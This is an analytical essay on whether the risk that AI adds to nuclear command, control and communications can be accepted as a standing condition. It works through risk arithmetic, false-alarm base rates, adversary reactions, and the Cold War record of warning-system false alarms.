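# Accepting AI risk in nuclear command, control and communications as a standing condition

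## Nuclear command and control, and the case for accepting AI risk in it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state controls its nuclear weapons. Outsiders know the American system best. It grew piece by piece. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces the system's beginnings to a chain of fifty-seven Arctic radar stations that the United States and Canada developed in 1955 to detect Soviet bombers. Radars for detecting ballistic missiles followed in 1961 and infrared satellites in the 1970s, and the last significant upgrade came in the 1980s. Today the system has more than 250 components, some of them simple telephone lines, and the Pentagon is replacing many of the older ones.

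That replacement has raised the question of how much artificial intelligence (AI) the new system should contain. AI might help officers tell a real attack from a false alarm. It might also contribute to unintended use, meaning the use of nuclear weapons by accident, without authority, or by a leader who wrongly believes an attack is under way. Governments have lived with some risk of unintended use for as long as they have had nuclear weapons. One argument is that they can live with the risk from AI on the same terms, permanently, regardless of who is in office or how the technology changes.

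### The five functions and the always/never demand

The Pentagon divides the work of NC3 into five functions, and a missile attack would call on all of them.

Situation monitoring would come first. It involves collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces from sensors, classified intelligence and open sources, and it includes early warning. Satellites detect a missile's infrared signal within minutes of liftoff, while its engines are still burning. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile, which gives operators a second reading to compare with the satellite's.

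Decision-making is the function in which the president and senior advisers assess the threat, consult, and consider whether to use nuclear weapons. As early as 1957, Soviet missiles could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes. A president would have tens of minutes at best, and possibly far fewer, to choose a course of action, according to *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025). The president can choose in that time only because officers prepare and revise options long in advance, a function called planning. A binder of reference material, the Nuclear Decision Handbook or "Black Book", supports the president's choice.

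Force direction carries out the choice. Orders travel as Emergency Action Messages, by landline or radio, to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Force direction also includes halting operations and preventing unauthorised use. Force management is the daily work of assigning and training crews, maintaining weapons and keeping the forces ready.

Cortino and Murphy warn that the five functions blur together in a crisis. An AI tool that officers install for one function can therefore disturb another. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work on strategic stability for the Joint Staff, gives an example in a paper for *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the report of a roundtable held that February by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank. Software could generate new attack options very quickly during a crisis. This would help planning,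 but the flow of options could cause trouble for the people who have to choose among them.

All five functions must meet two requirements, known as "always/never". Nuclear weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, and they must never work otherwise. Cortino and Murphy call this a strict requirement and a difficult balance, because meeting one half can make the other harder to meet. Requiring a second officer to confirm an order makes a rogue launch harder, but that officer may be dead or out of contact when a genuine order arrives. Delegating authority to field commanders has the opposite effect.

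The Soviet Union went as far as building a semi-automated system, Perimetr, for the sake of "always". Once somebody had activated it and certain conditions held, it would enable a launch with no further action by the leadership. In Long's account, the Soviet state had no clear line of succession and little trust between civilians and the military, so it built an algorithmic form of delegation instead of naming successors or delegating authority to commanders. Perimetr made retaliation more certain, but an error in judging the conditions could have enabled a launch that no leader had ordered.

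### The kinds of AI

"AI" in this debate covers programs that work and fail in quite different ways. The oldest kind is rule-based software, which follows if/then statements that people have written. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists' report on an earlier workshop with thirty participants, calls this "classic AI". When such a program raises an alarm, an engineer can, at least in principle, find the rule responsible.

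Developers feed a predictive machine learning model large numbers of examples, such as images or sensor readings, and the model adjusts itself until it can classify new ones, pick out anomalies or forecast what comes next. Because nobody writes the resulting rules, the model may behave in ways its designers did not foresee, and even specialists often cannot explain a particular output. Its accuracy can fall when real conditions differ from the training data, a problem engineers call distribution shift. Opponents can also fool a model with tiny changes to an input or plant errors in it by tampering with the training data.

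Generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce new text, images or sound. They could write a realistic training scenario or recommend a military action, but they can also produce false statements that read as convincingly as true ones. Agents combine generative and predictive elements to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They sometimes follow an instruction literally but in a way that defeats its purpose.

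The possible uses also differ in how much training data they have. The United States has long records of past missile launches, so a model that classifies exhaust plumes can learn from real events. No comparable record exists of nuclear attacks on a nuclear-armed state, or of leaders deciding how to answer one. This shortage would matter most for decision support, meaning software that sorts information, assesses threats or proposes options for a human decision-maker. Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, which funded both gatherings. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop, he wrote that language models could fill the gap by inventing crisis scenarios and then training on them, though he saw clear risks in this.

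### The present extent of AI in NC3

Much of NC3 is secret, and public accounts are most definite about rule-based software. The United States uses such software at several points in its nuclear forces, for instance to combine data from multiple command centres for early warning. Human operators still interpret the incoming information and judge the threat (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*).

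The use of machine learning is less clear. The summary of the 2025 workshop says only that the United States is "likely exploring" it. In a background paper for the same event, Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists go further, writing that the military has used narrow AI tools for years to process signals intelligence and early-warning data, both inside and outside NC3.

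Other evidence tends to support the background paper. Long reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for much of the initial processing of satellite images, and that much American targeting, both nuclear and conventional, relies on those images. In missile warning, the Space Force accepted a new portion of its ground software, FORGE, for operational use on 23 September 2025. *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025) quotes an executive of the contractor, SciTec, claiming "AI/ML throughout the stack". If he is right, learned models already help to process the satellite data on which a nuclear warning would depend. But he was promoting his company's product, and the phrase does not specify what the models do or whether an alarm could depend on one of them.

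Other projects show what the military wants, which is weaker evidence of what it has. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce the number of false missile tracks. According to Agahi, it uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, sought bids for its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software is to merge satellite, radar, video and intelligence data and display results within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably two. Its alerts should support workflows in which an analyst takes part in each step, workflows that a person supervises and can step into, or fully automated workflows. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes the project in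 the context of conventional missile defence and the shortage of Patriot interceptors, so there is little basis for counting it as a nuclear system, although the same sensors can serve both conventional and nuclear purposes.

Wolfsthal and Stephenson could not tell from public reporting in 2025 whether any generative models were part of NC3. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the NC3 enterprise, said in October 2024 that his command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". He did not specify the kind of AI in the remarks that Trevithick quotes. A month later he explained that if a president asked how to carry out some action, he wanted to return with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. In March 2025 other officers named different uses, including finding the fastest and safest path for a message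 from the president to the forces, and predicting equipment faults. All these officers were describing wishes and development plans. Agents appear in the literature as a prospect; Long suggests that they could handle predictive maintenance and routine updates of cryptographic keys.

Observers disagree about how quickly AI is entering nuclear operations. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written on AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks (2026) that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence and office work, although efforts such as AI for NC3 cybersecurity continue. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi, describes AI as starting to creep into command, control and early warning. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* goes further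 and argues from government documents and contracting records that AI is increasingly entering systems for predicting a nuclear launch.

Part of this disagreement is about where NC3 ends. An intelligence tool that monitors launch preparations may belong to an ordinary military programme and yet supply information for situation monitoring, and an analyst who counts it will find much more AI in NC3 than one who does not. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop also saw a practical limit on adoption, because they thought much of the American system was too old to support AI immediately. Even less information is public about other nuclear-armed states, and the workshop had little open information about China.

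### The argument in premises

The case for accepting AI risk in NC3 appears in fragments, more often as an attitude than as an explicit argument. The numbered version here is a reconstruction.

1. Every nuclear arsenal carries some risk of unintended use.
2. Governments know this and keep their arsenals.
3. The risk persists under any technology.
4. AI adds little to the risk, or reduces it.
5. Therefore governments can accept AI risk in NC3 permanently, whoever governs and whatever the technology.

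Premise 1 follows from the tension inside always/never, because a force that is ready to launch on a proper order could also launch on an improper one, however small the chance. The American budget is plain evidence for the second half of premise 2. The Federation of American Scientists cites a Congressional Budget Office projection of nearly $1 trillion over ten years to operate, sustain and modernise US nuclear forces. A government that keeps its arsenal shows a risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk that a responsible authority is prepared to bear for a stated benefit, in this case deterrence. Premise 2 does not establish how much further risk the same government would bear for faster data processing, and a government that goes on paying for safeguards evidently does not regard even the old risk as settled.

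Premise 3 is easy to accept if it means only that the risk never reaches zero. But that leaves open whether a new technology could greatly increase or reduce the risk, which is what anyone who has to approve the technology most needs to know.

So the argument depends mostly on premise 4, which Long supports up to a point. He writes that the risk of a false alarm from AI is "likely modest" compared with the risk from today's semi-automated assessment of missile warnings. In force management he considers the risks "modest or negligible compared to the status quo", and he thinks AI might even prevent errors like those the Air Force made in handling nuclear weapons and components in 2007. His comparison is fair, because the existing system can also raise false alarms, and a state that refuses AI keeps whatever risk it already has.

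Agahi describes some ways software could lower the risk. It could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect that a sensor's readings fit the pattern of a faulty instrument. But she cautions that a program that detects a launch reliably may still lack the political and military context that shows whether the launch is a threat. She says the overall effect depends on reliability and on safeguards that keep human judgment in place.

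Long does not hold premise 4 for every use of AI either. He places a digital adviser that recommends courses of action to a president nearer the risky end of his scale, software that reassigns missiles to targets in real time at the risky end even if a human must authorise it, and a machine that decides alone at the extreme. Few people defend letting a machine decide alone, though Wolfsthal and Stephenson note that some analysts favour delegating nuclear decisions to automated systems. China and the United States agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

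The step from premise 4 to the conclusion is weaker than any of the premises. Long's estimates concern particular functions and the technology of 2026, while the conclusion covers all functions and all future technology, including kinds of AI that nobody has yet built. To support the conclusion, premise 4 would have to be a forecast that no later system will add much risk, and nothing in Long's reasoning supports such a forecast. The roundtable he wrote for, which had more than sixty participants, declined to give a general verdict on whether AI makes the nuclear domain safer. Among the policy options that the Federation of American Scientists drew from it are "firebreaks", which are close to the opposite of accepting the risk once and for all because they would require new review, testing and authorisation before a tool approved for a support task moves to a more sensitive one.

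Even if AI lowers the risk relative to the present system, some other change might lower it more. Supporters of AI often hope that it will give a president more time to decide. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop observed that a state can create decision time in several ways, including changes of doctrine, and that some of these may be less risky than AI. They also feared that rapid machine analysis would encourage leaders to decide sooner, using up the time it saved.

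The officers who advocate AI in NC3 mostly argue on other grounds. At the panel Trevithick attended, Major General Ty Neuman, who directs plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, said that without AI "we're going to lose", and he pointed to the volume of data that future networks will carry. This argument from military competition could justify a large risk as readily as a small one, and it does not depend on premise 4. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force acknowledged risks and expected testing and oversight to reduce some of them, which implies continued checking.

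### Two readings of "enduring requirement"

The conclusion is sometimes phrased as a claim that tolerance for AI risk is an "enduring requirement" of NC3. This phrase can mean two things, which lead to different policies. It can mean standing acceptance, where AI risk is a permanent condition of NC3 that officials need not decide about again. It can also mean a standing limit, where risk must always stay below a set level, whatever the technology.

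Suppose a contractor offers to replace a rule-based missile tracker with one that has learned from data. Under standing acceptance, officials don't need to make a new decision about risk, because they have already agreed to bear the risk of AI in general. Under a standing limit, the old tracker stays unless someone can show that the risk with the new one is below the set level. Premises 1 to 3 don't favor either policy, because the fact that every arsenal will always carry some risk is as good a reason to cap the risk as to stop deliberating about it.

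Official usage can mislead here because defence documents usually give these words a different meaning from either reading. In NC3 doctrine, "enduring" usually describes equipment that can keep working through a war, such as a command post that still functions long after the first strikes. The Defense Innovation Unit uses the word for work that continues after a prototype has been demonstrated. In defence procurement, a "requirement" is a capability that a military authority has formally confirmed the forces should have. A Pentagon paper that listed AI for missile warning as an enduring requirement might therefore mean only that the forces need such software and that it must survive an attack, which would not be evidence that anyone had accepted the risk.

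Always/never is a requirement in the everyday sense, and it takes the form of a standing limit. Taken literally, "never" sets that limit at zero, which no arsenal can meet, by premise 1. To apply a limit to a proposed tracker, officials would need a level above zero and a way to measure against it. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American metrics for assessing AI proposals in NC3. Wolfsthal and Stephenson added that AI may blend into core NC3 systems by default as ordinary computing comes to depend on it. A government could then end up with standing acceptance without having decided on it.

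## Separating the risk AI adds from the risk already there

An official who has to approve a new missile tracker can do little with the total probability that something will go wrong with a nuclear arsenal. The more useful figure is the difference the tracker makes, which is its added risk:

*added risk = yearly probability of unintended use with the component − yearly probability without it*

The added risk is negative if the component makes the arsenal safer. The probabilities with and without the component both describe the whole system, including its people, so the first must account for any change in behaviour that the component causes. A tracker that is rarely wrong can still add risk if officers stop checking their other instruments because of it.

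Small differences in yearly risk add up over decades. If the baseline risk of unintended use is 1% every year (a round number for illustration, not an estimate) and the years are independent, the probability of at least one unintended use in 30 years is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^30, or about 26%. A component that raises the yearly risk to 1.1% increases the 30-year probability to 28.2%, while one that lowers the yearly risk to 0.9% reduces it to 23.8%.

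A country could hardly tell from experience which of the two components it had installed, because its chance of getting through the 30 years unharmed would be 72% with the worse one and 76% with the better one. A record without disaster is also weak evidence about the baseline risk. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) attributes the Cold War's base rate of zero to people successfully managing, sometimes only barely, a risk that stayed high throughout.

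### Why accepting a baseline does not cover an increase

The case for standing acceptance relies on the claim that AI's risk is smaller than one governments already accept. Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, calls reasoning of this form the "sheer size fallacy". In the excerpt that Curry (2013) reprints under the same title, the fallacy is to conclude that because one risk is accepted, any smaller risk should be accepted too.

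A government that installs an AI component in its nuclear command system keeps the risk from its arsenal and takes on the component's risk as well. It can't justify the component's risk just by showing that it is the smaller of the two, as it could if it had to choose between them. The government already had deterrence, its reason for bearing the first risk, before it added the component, so the component needs a benefit of its own. Without that requirement, approvals would have no stopping point. Ten components that each add a hundredth of a percentage point all look tiny beside a baseline of 1%, but together they raise it to 1.1%.

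Measuring only the size of a risk also leaves out who bears it. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives the example of someone who risks a life to earn a fortune. It matters whether the life is their own or somebody else's, even if the expected harm is the same. A faster warning system mainly benefits the state that owns it, while a mistaken launch would kill people in other countries.

A government could still be right to accept a small added risk for the sake of much more reliable communications after an attack. But it would have to weigh that benefit against the added risk, and already living with an older risk doesn't help it do so.

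No state with usable nuclear weapons can reach zero total risk, so supporters of AI in NC3 can fairly object when critics demand it. A state can still meet a standard of zero added risk, under which the new arrangement must be no more dangerous than the old one. It can do so by leaving the AI component out or by pairing it with a safeguard that removes at least as much risk as the component adds. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want the United States and China to adopt a goal of this kind. The two countries would agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, whether or not humans are in the loop, and then set numerical limits. The paper proposes testing whole configurations of AI and non-AI systems together. It concedes that countries may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, in which case the goal would still make sense but nobody could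 show that a given system met it.

### How a better sensor can increase the risk

Many of the hopes for AI in NC3 concern warning. Whether a more accurate sensor lowers the risk depends on how people respond to its alarms.

Suppose a warning system assesses a long series of events, such as rocket launches, fires and sensor glitches, and one event in a million is a real attack. The system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 10,000. In a million events there will be about one real attack and about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

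*(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 1%*

If machine learning cuts the false alarms tenfold, about ten remain in every million events, and the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 9%. This is a large improvement, but ten out of eleven alarms are still false.

The risk from false alarms is their number multiplied by the chance that leaders launch in response to one. If leaders become twenty times readier to act on an alarm from the improved system, the risk doubles:

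| Per million assessed events | Older system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 1% | about 9% |
| Assumed chance that leaders launch on a false alarm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Expected mistaken launches | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The twentyfold change is an assumption, and the improved system would be safer if the change were less than tenfold. Some increase in readiness is reasonable, since an alarm from the improved system is about nine times as likely to be true. Other reasons for trusting it more are less sound. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, point out that attacks are so rare that a warning system will correctly report "no attack" again and again, which can convince its operators it is more accurate than it is. In the example, a broken system that never raised an alarm would be right 999,999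 times in a million.

The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If one event in a thousand were an attack, as a leader might believe in a severe crisis, an alarm from the older system would be real about 91% of the time. If the true rate were still one in a million, that leader would treat an alarm with a 1% chance of being real as nearly certain, and better sensors would not correct the mistaken belief behind this error.

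Adding a second, independent sensor improves an alarm's reliability more than making the first sensor ten times better. Early-warning organisations therefore want both satellites and radars to detect an attack, a rule known as "dual phenomenology". If each sensor has the error rates of the older system and their errors are unrelated, both will raise a false alarm together only once in 100 million events. An alarm from both is then about 99% likely to be real.

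That figure no longer holds if the errors share a source. Software that merges the two data streams before anyone sees them can create such a source. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards because they all depend on the same thing. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* raises this concern about China, where the military's push for faster reactions and its attempts to fuse data from several sensors weaken dual phenomenology and create more opportunities for false positives.

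In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that an AI assigned to integrate all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, since a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Only someone who could look beyond the sensors could see the error. His example counts against designs that feed the AI only sensor data, and a system that also checked which tapes were running might have caught the mistake.

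### The case that AI lowers the risk

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) analyses how AI could change nuclear risk. Researchers at CNA, an American research organisation, wrote it for the State Department. They reviewed the literature, sketched the AI-enabled nuclear forces that the United States, Russia and China might have around 2035, and held two day-long workshops with specialists. They found that AI could raise the risk through technical faults and the way people rely on machines, and by making the military balance harder for leaders to judge. It could lower the risk by making weapons more secure, helping forces and networks survive an attack, giving leaders more time and helping them de-escalate. Other uses, including maintenance, planning and missile defence, could raise or lower the risk.

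They reached no conclusion about the net effect, because too much depends on what each country does and how well it does it. They had in mind an older theory in international relations, whose supporters tried and failed to predict war by classifying technologies as offensive or defensive. They note that barbed wire protects a defender but can also help an attacker hold captured ground, or be wrapped around a baseball bat to make a weapon.

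McDonnell and colleagues define nuclear risk to include not only unintended use but also the risk that an attempted nuclear strike fails or that a well-informed leader deliberately escalates. Predictive maintenance, which replaces a part just before it breaks, makes a failed strike less likely, but they are unsure how it would affect a leader's decision to escalate. A claim that AI "reduces nuclear risk" may therefore refer only to failed launches, not to launches that should never happen.

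Better warning is the first benefit that supporters cite. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Tamburrini (2023) quotes, recommended AI for early warning, early launch detection and the fusion of data from multiple sensors. If such systems made fewer errors, leaders would be less likely to miss an attack or to respond to an imaginary one. But there is little data on real attacks to train them on. Falcone and colleagues warn that a model trained too heavily on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Simulated attacks could fill the gap, but Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang write in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) that a model trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might pick up warning signs that mean little in practice, and then mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one.

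A more promising idea is an AI adviser that looks for evidence that an alarm is false. Jaganath Sankaran, who proposed it in War on the Rocks in 2019, wanted such a system to counsel restraint when leaders are short of time and overloaded with information. McDonnell and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could train option-generating software to avoid escalation. They write that most of President Kennedy's advisers in the Cuban missile crisis recommended steps that would have led to war, and that a future president may have no persuasive dissenter in the room. These proposals directly address the problem in the sensor example, since they would make leaders less ready to act on a false alarm. The drawback is on the "always" side, because a president who had learned to trust such an adviser might disregard a real attack, and an enemy who knew about it would try to deceive it.

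Supporters also expect AI to give leaders more time. McDonnell and colleagues estimate that carrying out a president's order would take 5 to 15 minutes of the roughly half-hour before a missile arrives. Faster analysis before the decision and faster transmission after it would leave more time to think. Earlier warning could help even more. At the start of the Cuban missile crisis, at least 36 hours passed between when Soviet forces were photographed and when senior officials were alerted. Software that sorts images could shorten such a delay.

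But a rival can use the same technology to attack faster. McDonnell and colleagues describe a possible spiral in which each state speeds up to gain an advantage and all end up with less time. A leader who thinks an enemy's AI-enabled weapons could disarm the country within minutes may assume the worst about the first report of an attack. Faster transmission also leaves less time to stop a mistaken order.

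The argument from human error is strongest for work far from the launch decision. People mislabel components, overlook a colleague's breakdown and admit the wrong person to a storage site. The Pentagon requires continuous evaluation of everyone who works with nuclear weapons, including their finances, drug use and mental health. Lin suggests that AI could search this information and flag cases for human review. It could also help confirm a person's identity, for instance from their gait. McDonnell and colleagues add that AI could monitor supply chains for faulty or suspect parts.

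These tools can fail too. A biometric gate might admit an intruder or, in an emergency, lock out the proper crew. Guards and analysts who rely on a system for years may lose the skill to notice when it is wrong. But most of these errors leave time for someone to intervene, and an intruder with a stolen pass would still have to get past other barriers to cause a nuclear explosion. It is more plausible that AI lowers the total risk here than in warning or in advice to a president.

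Cyber defence is less clear-cut. AI can watch a network for intruders and help repair its weaknesses, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that an adversary's use of AI could pose new threats to command and control. A state would not remove this threat by refusing AI, because its adversaries could still use AI against the older network.

### Reactions and side effects

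A component can lower the risk of a mistaken launch by its owner and still raise the risk of nuclear war. The European Leadership Network (2025) stresses that the effect on deterrence depends on what other states perceive and how they counter it. Suppose a new system cuts the yearly risk of a mistaken American launch by 0.1 percentage points, but a rival responds with a change that raises its own risk of a mistaken launch by 0.2 points. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch by either state would rise by about 0.1 points, even though the United States would see an improvement in its own procedures.

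*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that AI could make it much easier to locate hidden warheads, missiles and submarines, so every nuclear power would have to assume a greater risk of losing its arsenal in a first strike. Klare and Liang expect that a state in this position might put more warheads on missiles that it could launch on warning. A false alarm would then be more dangerous, even if that state had installed no AI itself.

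*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested how people react to automation in another country's arsenal. It gave British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries that might help, and it varied the threat at random. Members of the public who read that Russia would carry out a nuclear threat through an automated system saw Russia as more dangerous, and supported military spending more strongly, than those who read a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. The two threats also differed in explicitness, so automation may not explain all of this reaction. The experiment also concerned automated launch, a far more alarming use of AI than missile tracking. The results are therefore better evidence that automation can provoke a response than of how strongly people would respond to an ordinary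 warning tool.

Mutual suspicion can also make states less careful about adding AI to nuclear systems. Interviews and a table-top exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) supported existing worries about a "race to the bottom", in which states spread AI tools through these systems in the hope of moving first. Saltini and Pan think a state that feels at a disadvantage may accept more risk for the sake of speed.

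Other effects begin in systems that nobody classes as nuclear. This is the main theme of *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) by Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, former head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. An image-recognition program or a language model may contribute to an intelligence assessment that goes into a briefing and shapes a president's view of a crisis. The president may not know that AI was involved. Shanahan grants that AI could improve warning and weapon safety, but he judges that the danger from much faster decisions or less human involvement probably outweighs the benefits.

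Pentagon policy makes it more likely that AI in conventional systems will affect nuclear ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the department's strategy for joining up command and control across all its forces, in which AI is central to processing incoming data and integration with NC3 is one of five lines of effort. Klare and Liang worry that software planning a limited conventional attack could give too little weight to escalation and select a target that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also supported nuclear forces, the other side might see the start of a nuclear attack. No AI would be in NC3, so a review of NC3 components alone would find no added risk.

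### Choosing the right comparison

In practice, analysts must choose what the system without the AI component looks like, and that choice can determine how much risk they attribute to AI. The discussion so far has taken this baseline for granted.

Today's equipment is often the wrong baseline for measuring the risk AI adds, because the Pentagon is replacing much of it anyway. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, explains that the move from analogue to digital equipment promises speed and resilience but also creates new weaknesses to cyberattack and electronic interference. A study that compared a new AI-enabled system with the old analogue one would mix the effects of AI with those of digital technology. A fairer comparison is with a new system that lacks the AI component. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop also recognised that the existing system already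 contains AI. If each new tool is compared only with last year's system, the baseline will include the risk from earlier AI additions, and no one may ever decide whether to accept the total risk from a long series of small increases.

The comparison should also include ways of getting the same benefit without AI. To give presidents more time to decide, Falcone and colleagues support "decide under attack", a policy proposed by the retired admiral James Winnefeld. Since 1979 American presidents have had the option of launching missiles on warning, before enemy warheads arrive. Under Winnefeld's policy, a president could respond to a warning with a delayed order and cancel it if the warning proved false. If the warning was true and the president was killed or cut off, the forces would still carry out the order. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of American silo-based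 missiles survive a first strike, which weakens the original reason for launching quickly.

This policy would add a risk, because a delayed order is safe only if the cancellation gets through. Its advocates admit that an enemy might fake an attack on several warning systems and then disrupt communications. Lin mentions the more drastic option of giving up silo-based missiles altogether. A state without them would have no need to launch them on warning, so a false alarm would matter less, whatever its cause. He takes no position on whether the United States should do this, and giving up the silos would weaken deterrence in a way that a software upgrade would not. Klare and Liang would keep warning systems separate from the systems that authorise a launch, with a human carrying information from one to the other.

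Officials who cannot calculate these risks still have to choose, and Lin offers five principles to help them weigh benefits against drawbacks. First, humans remain the most important element of nuclear command, though keeping a human in the loop is little comfort if everything that person knows comes from the machine. Second, officials should judge AI together with the rest of a country's nuclear posture. Third, states should not count on treaties to restrain their rivals' AI, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it actually runs. Fourth, each state can still limit the risks from its own systems. Fifth, states should look for uses of AI, such as access control, that strengthen human control.

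For the fourth principle he lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky:

- mistakes have minor consequences
- commercial users are pursuing something similar
- people have time to review the output
- there is a clear truth to test the output against
- the rest of the system can work without the AI
- some independent means exists of limiting the damage if it fails

Predictive maintenance meets most of these conditions. Software that advises a president how to respond during an attack meets hardly any, since it would have to judge an enemy's intentions within minutes. A missile tracker trained on data falls in between. Engineers can test it against past launches and keep the old tracker running beside it, but an error could be catastrophic and there would be little time to find it.

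Lin warns that the six conditions have no common scale. Counting them can rank proposals, but it cannot show whether a tracker raises or lowers risk overall. The ranking could also differ between countries under his second principle. If a government plans to launch silo missiles on warning, a false track could lead to a launch decision within minutes. Officers in a country whose forces can wait out an attack would have time to discover that no missile was there.

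## The record of false alarms before modern AI

Premise 3 in the case for standing acceptance is that the risk of unintended use persists under any technology. We can check this against the Cold War record. Long before machine learning, American and Soviet warning systems several times reported attacks that were not happening. Official inquiries and declassified papers describe the main American cases almost minute by minute, but much less is public about the Soviet ones.

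### How often the American system raised an alarm

NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, was responsible for deciding whether North America was under attack. It sent its assessments to three other command posts: the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland.

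When data suggested a launch, officers at the four posts held a conference call. In 1980, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee asked Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater to investigate that summer's alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes three grades of call. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared what they were seeing. A threat assessment conference added more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began the first steps to help forces survive. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

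| | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Most of the routine calls happened because the equipment was sensitive. An infrared satellite that misses no launches will also pick up many other things in the atmosphere and on the ground that can look like a rocket motor. The military lived with these false alarms as a permanent condition and had a procedure for dismissing them with little effort.

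Two of the four threat assessment conferences also began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar detected a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launched from a submarine. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to be on a path that might end in the United States.

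The other two conferences began with faults inside NORAD's computers. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that its computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. This was an estimate, because nobody had recorded such incidents before June 1980. The historical count is therefore least reliable for software and hardware errors, the failures most like a fault in an AI component.

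### The simulated attack of November 1979

In November 1979 NORAD planned to test new warning software by simulating a world war. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was supposed to use an off-line backup system. On 9 November the simulated attack appeared on the live warning screens instead, and SAC and the Pentagon saw it too. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive.

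Many accounts, including PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, blame the false alarm on a training tape put into the wrong computer. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the press version from the time a distortion. NORAD was using the attack software to test its computers when the data crossed into the live display. Its commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce how this happened, and he was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had made the error. This correction does not affect Lin's argument about an AI that sees only sensor data, because the argument does not depend on how the data arrived.

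Within minutes of the alarm, ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Meanwhile, officers looked at the raw satellite data and checked with the radar sites, and found no sign of an attack. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the simulated data flowed for three minutes, and eight minutes after the data first appeared, NORAD assessed with confidence that no attack was under way. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD reached the opposite conclusion after eight minutes. That account is hard to reconcile with the one NORAD's own officers gave Hart. They told him that almost from the start they thought the warning was very probably false.

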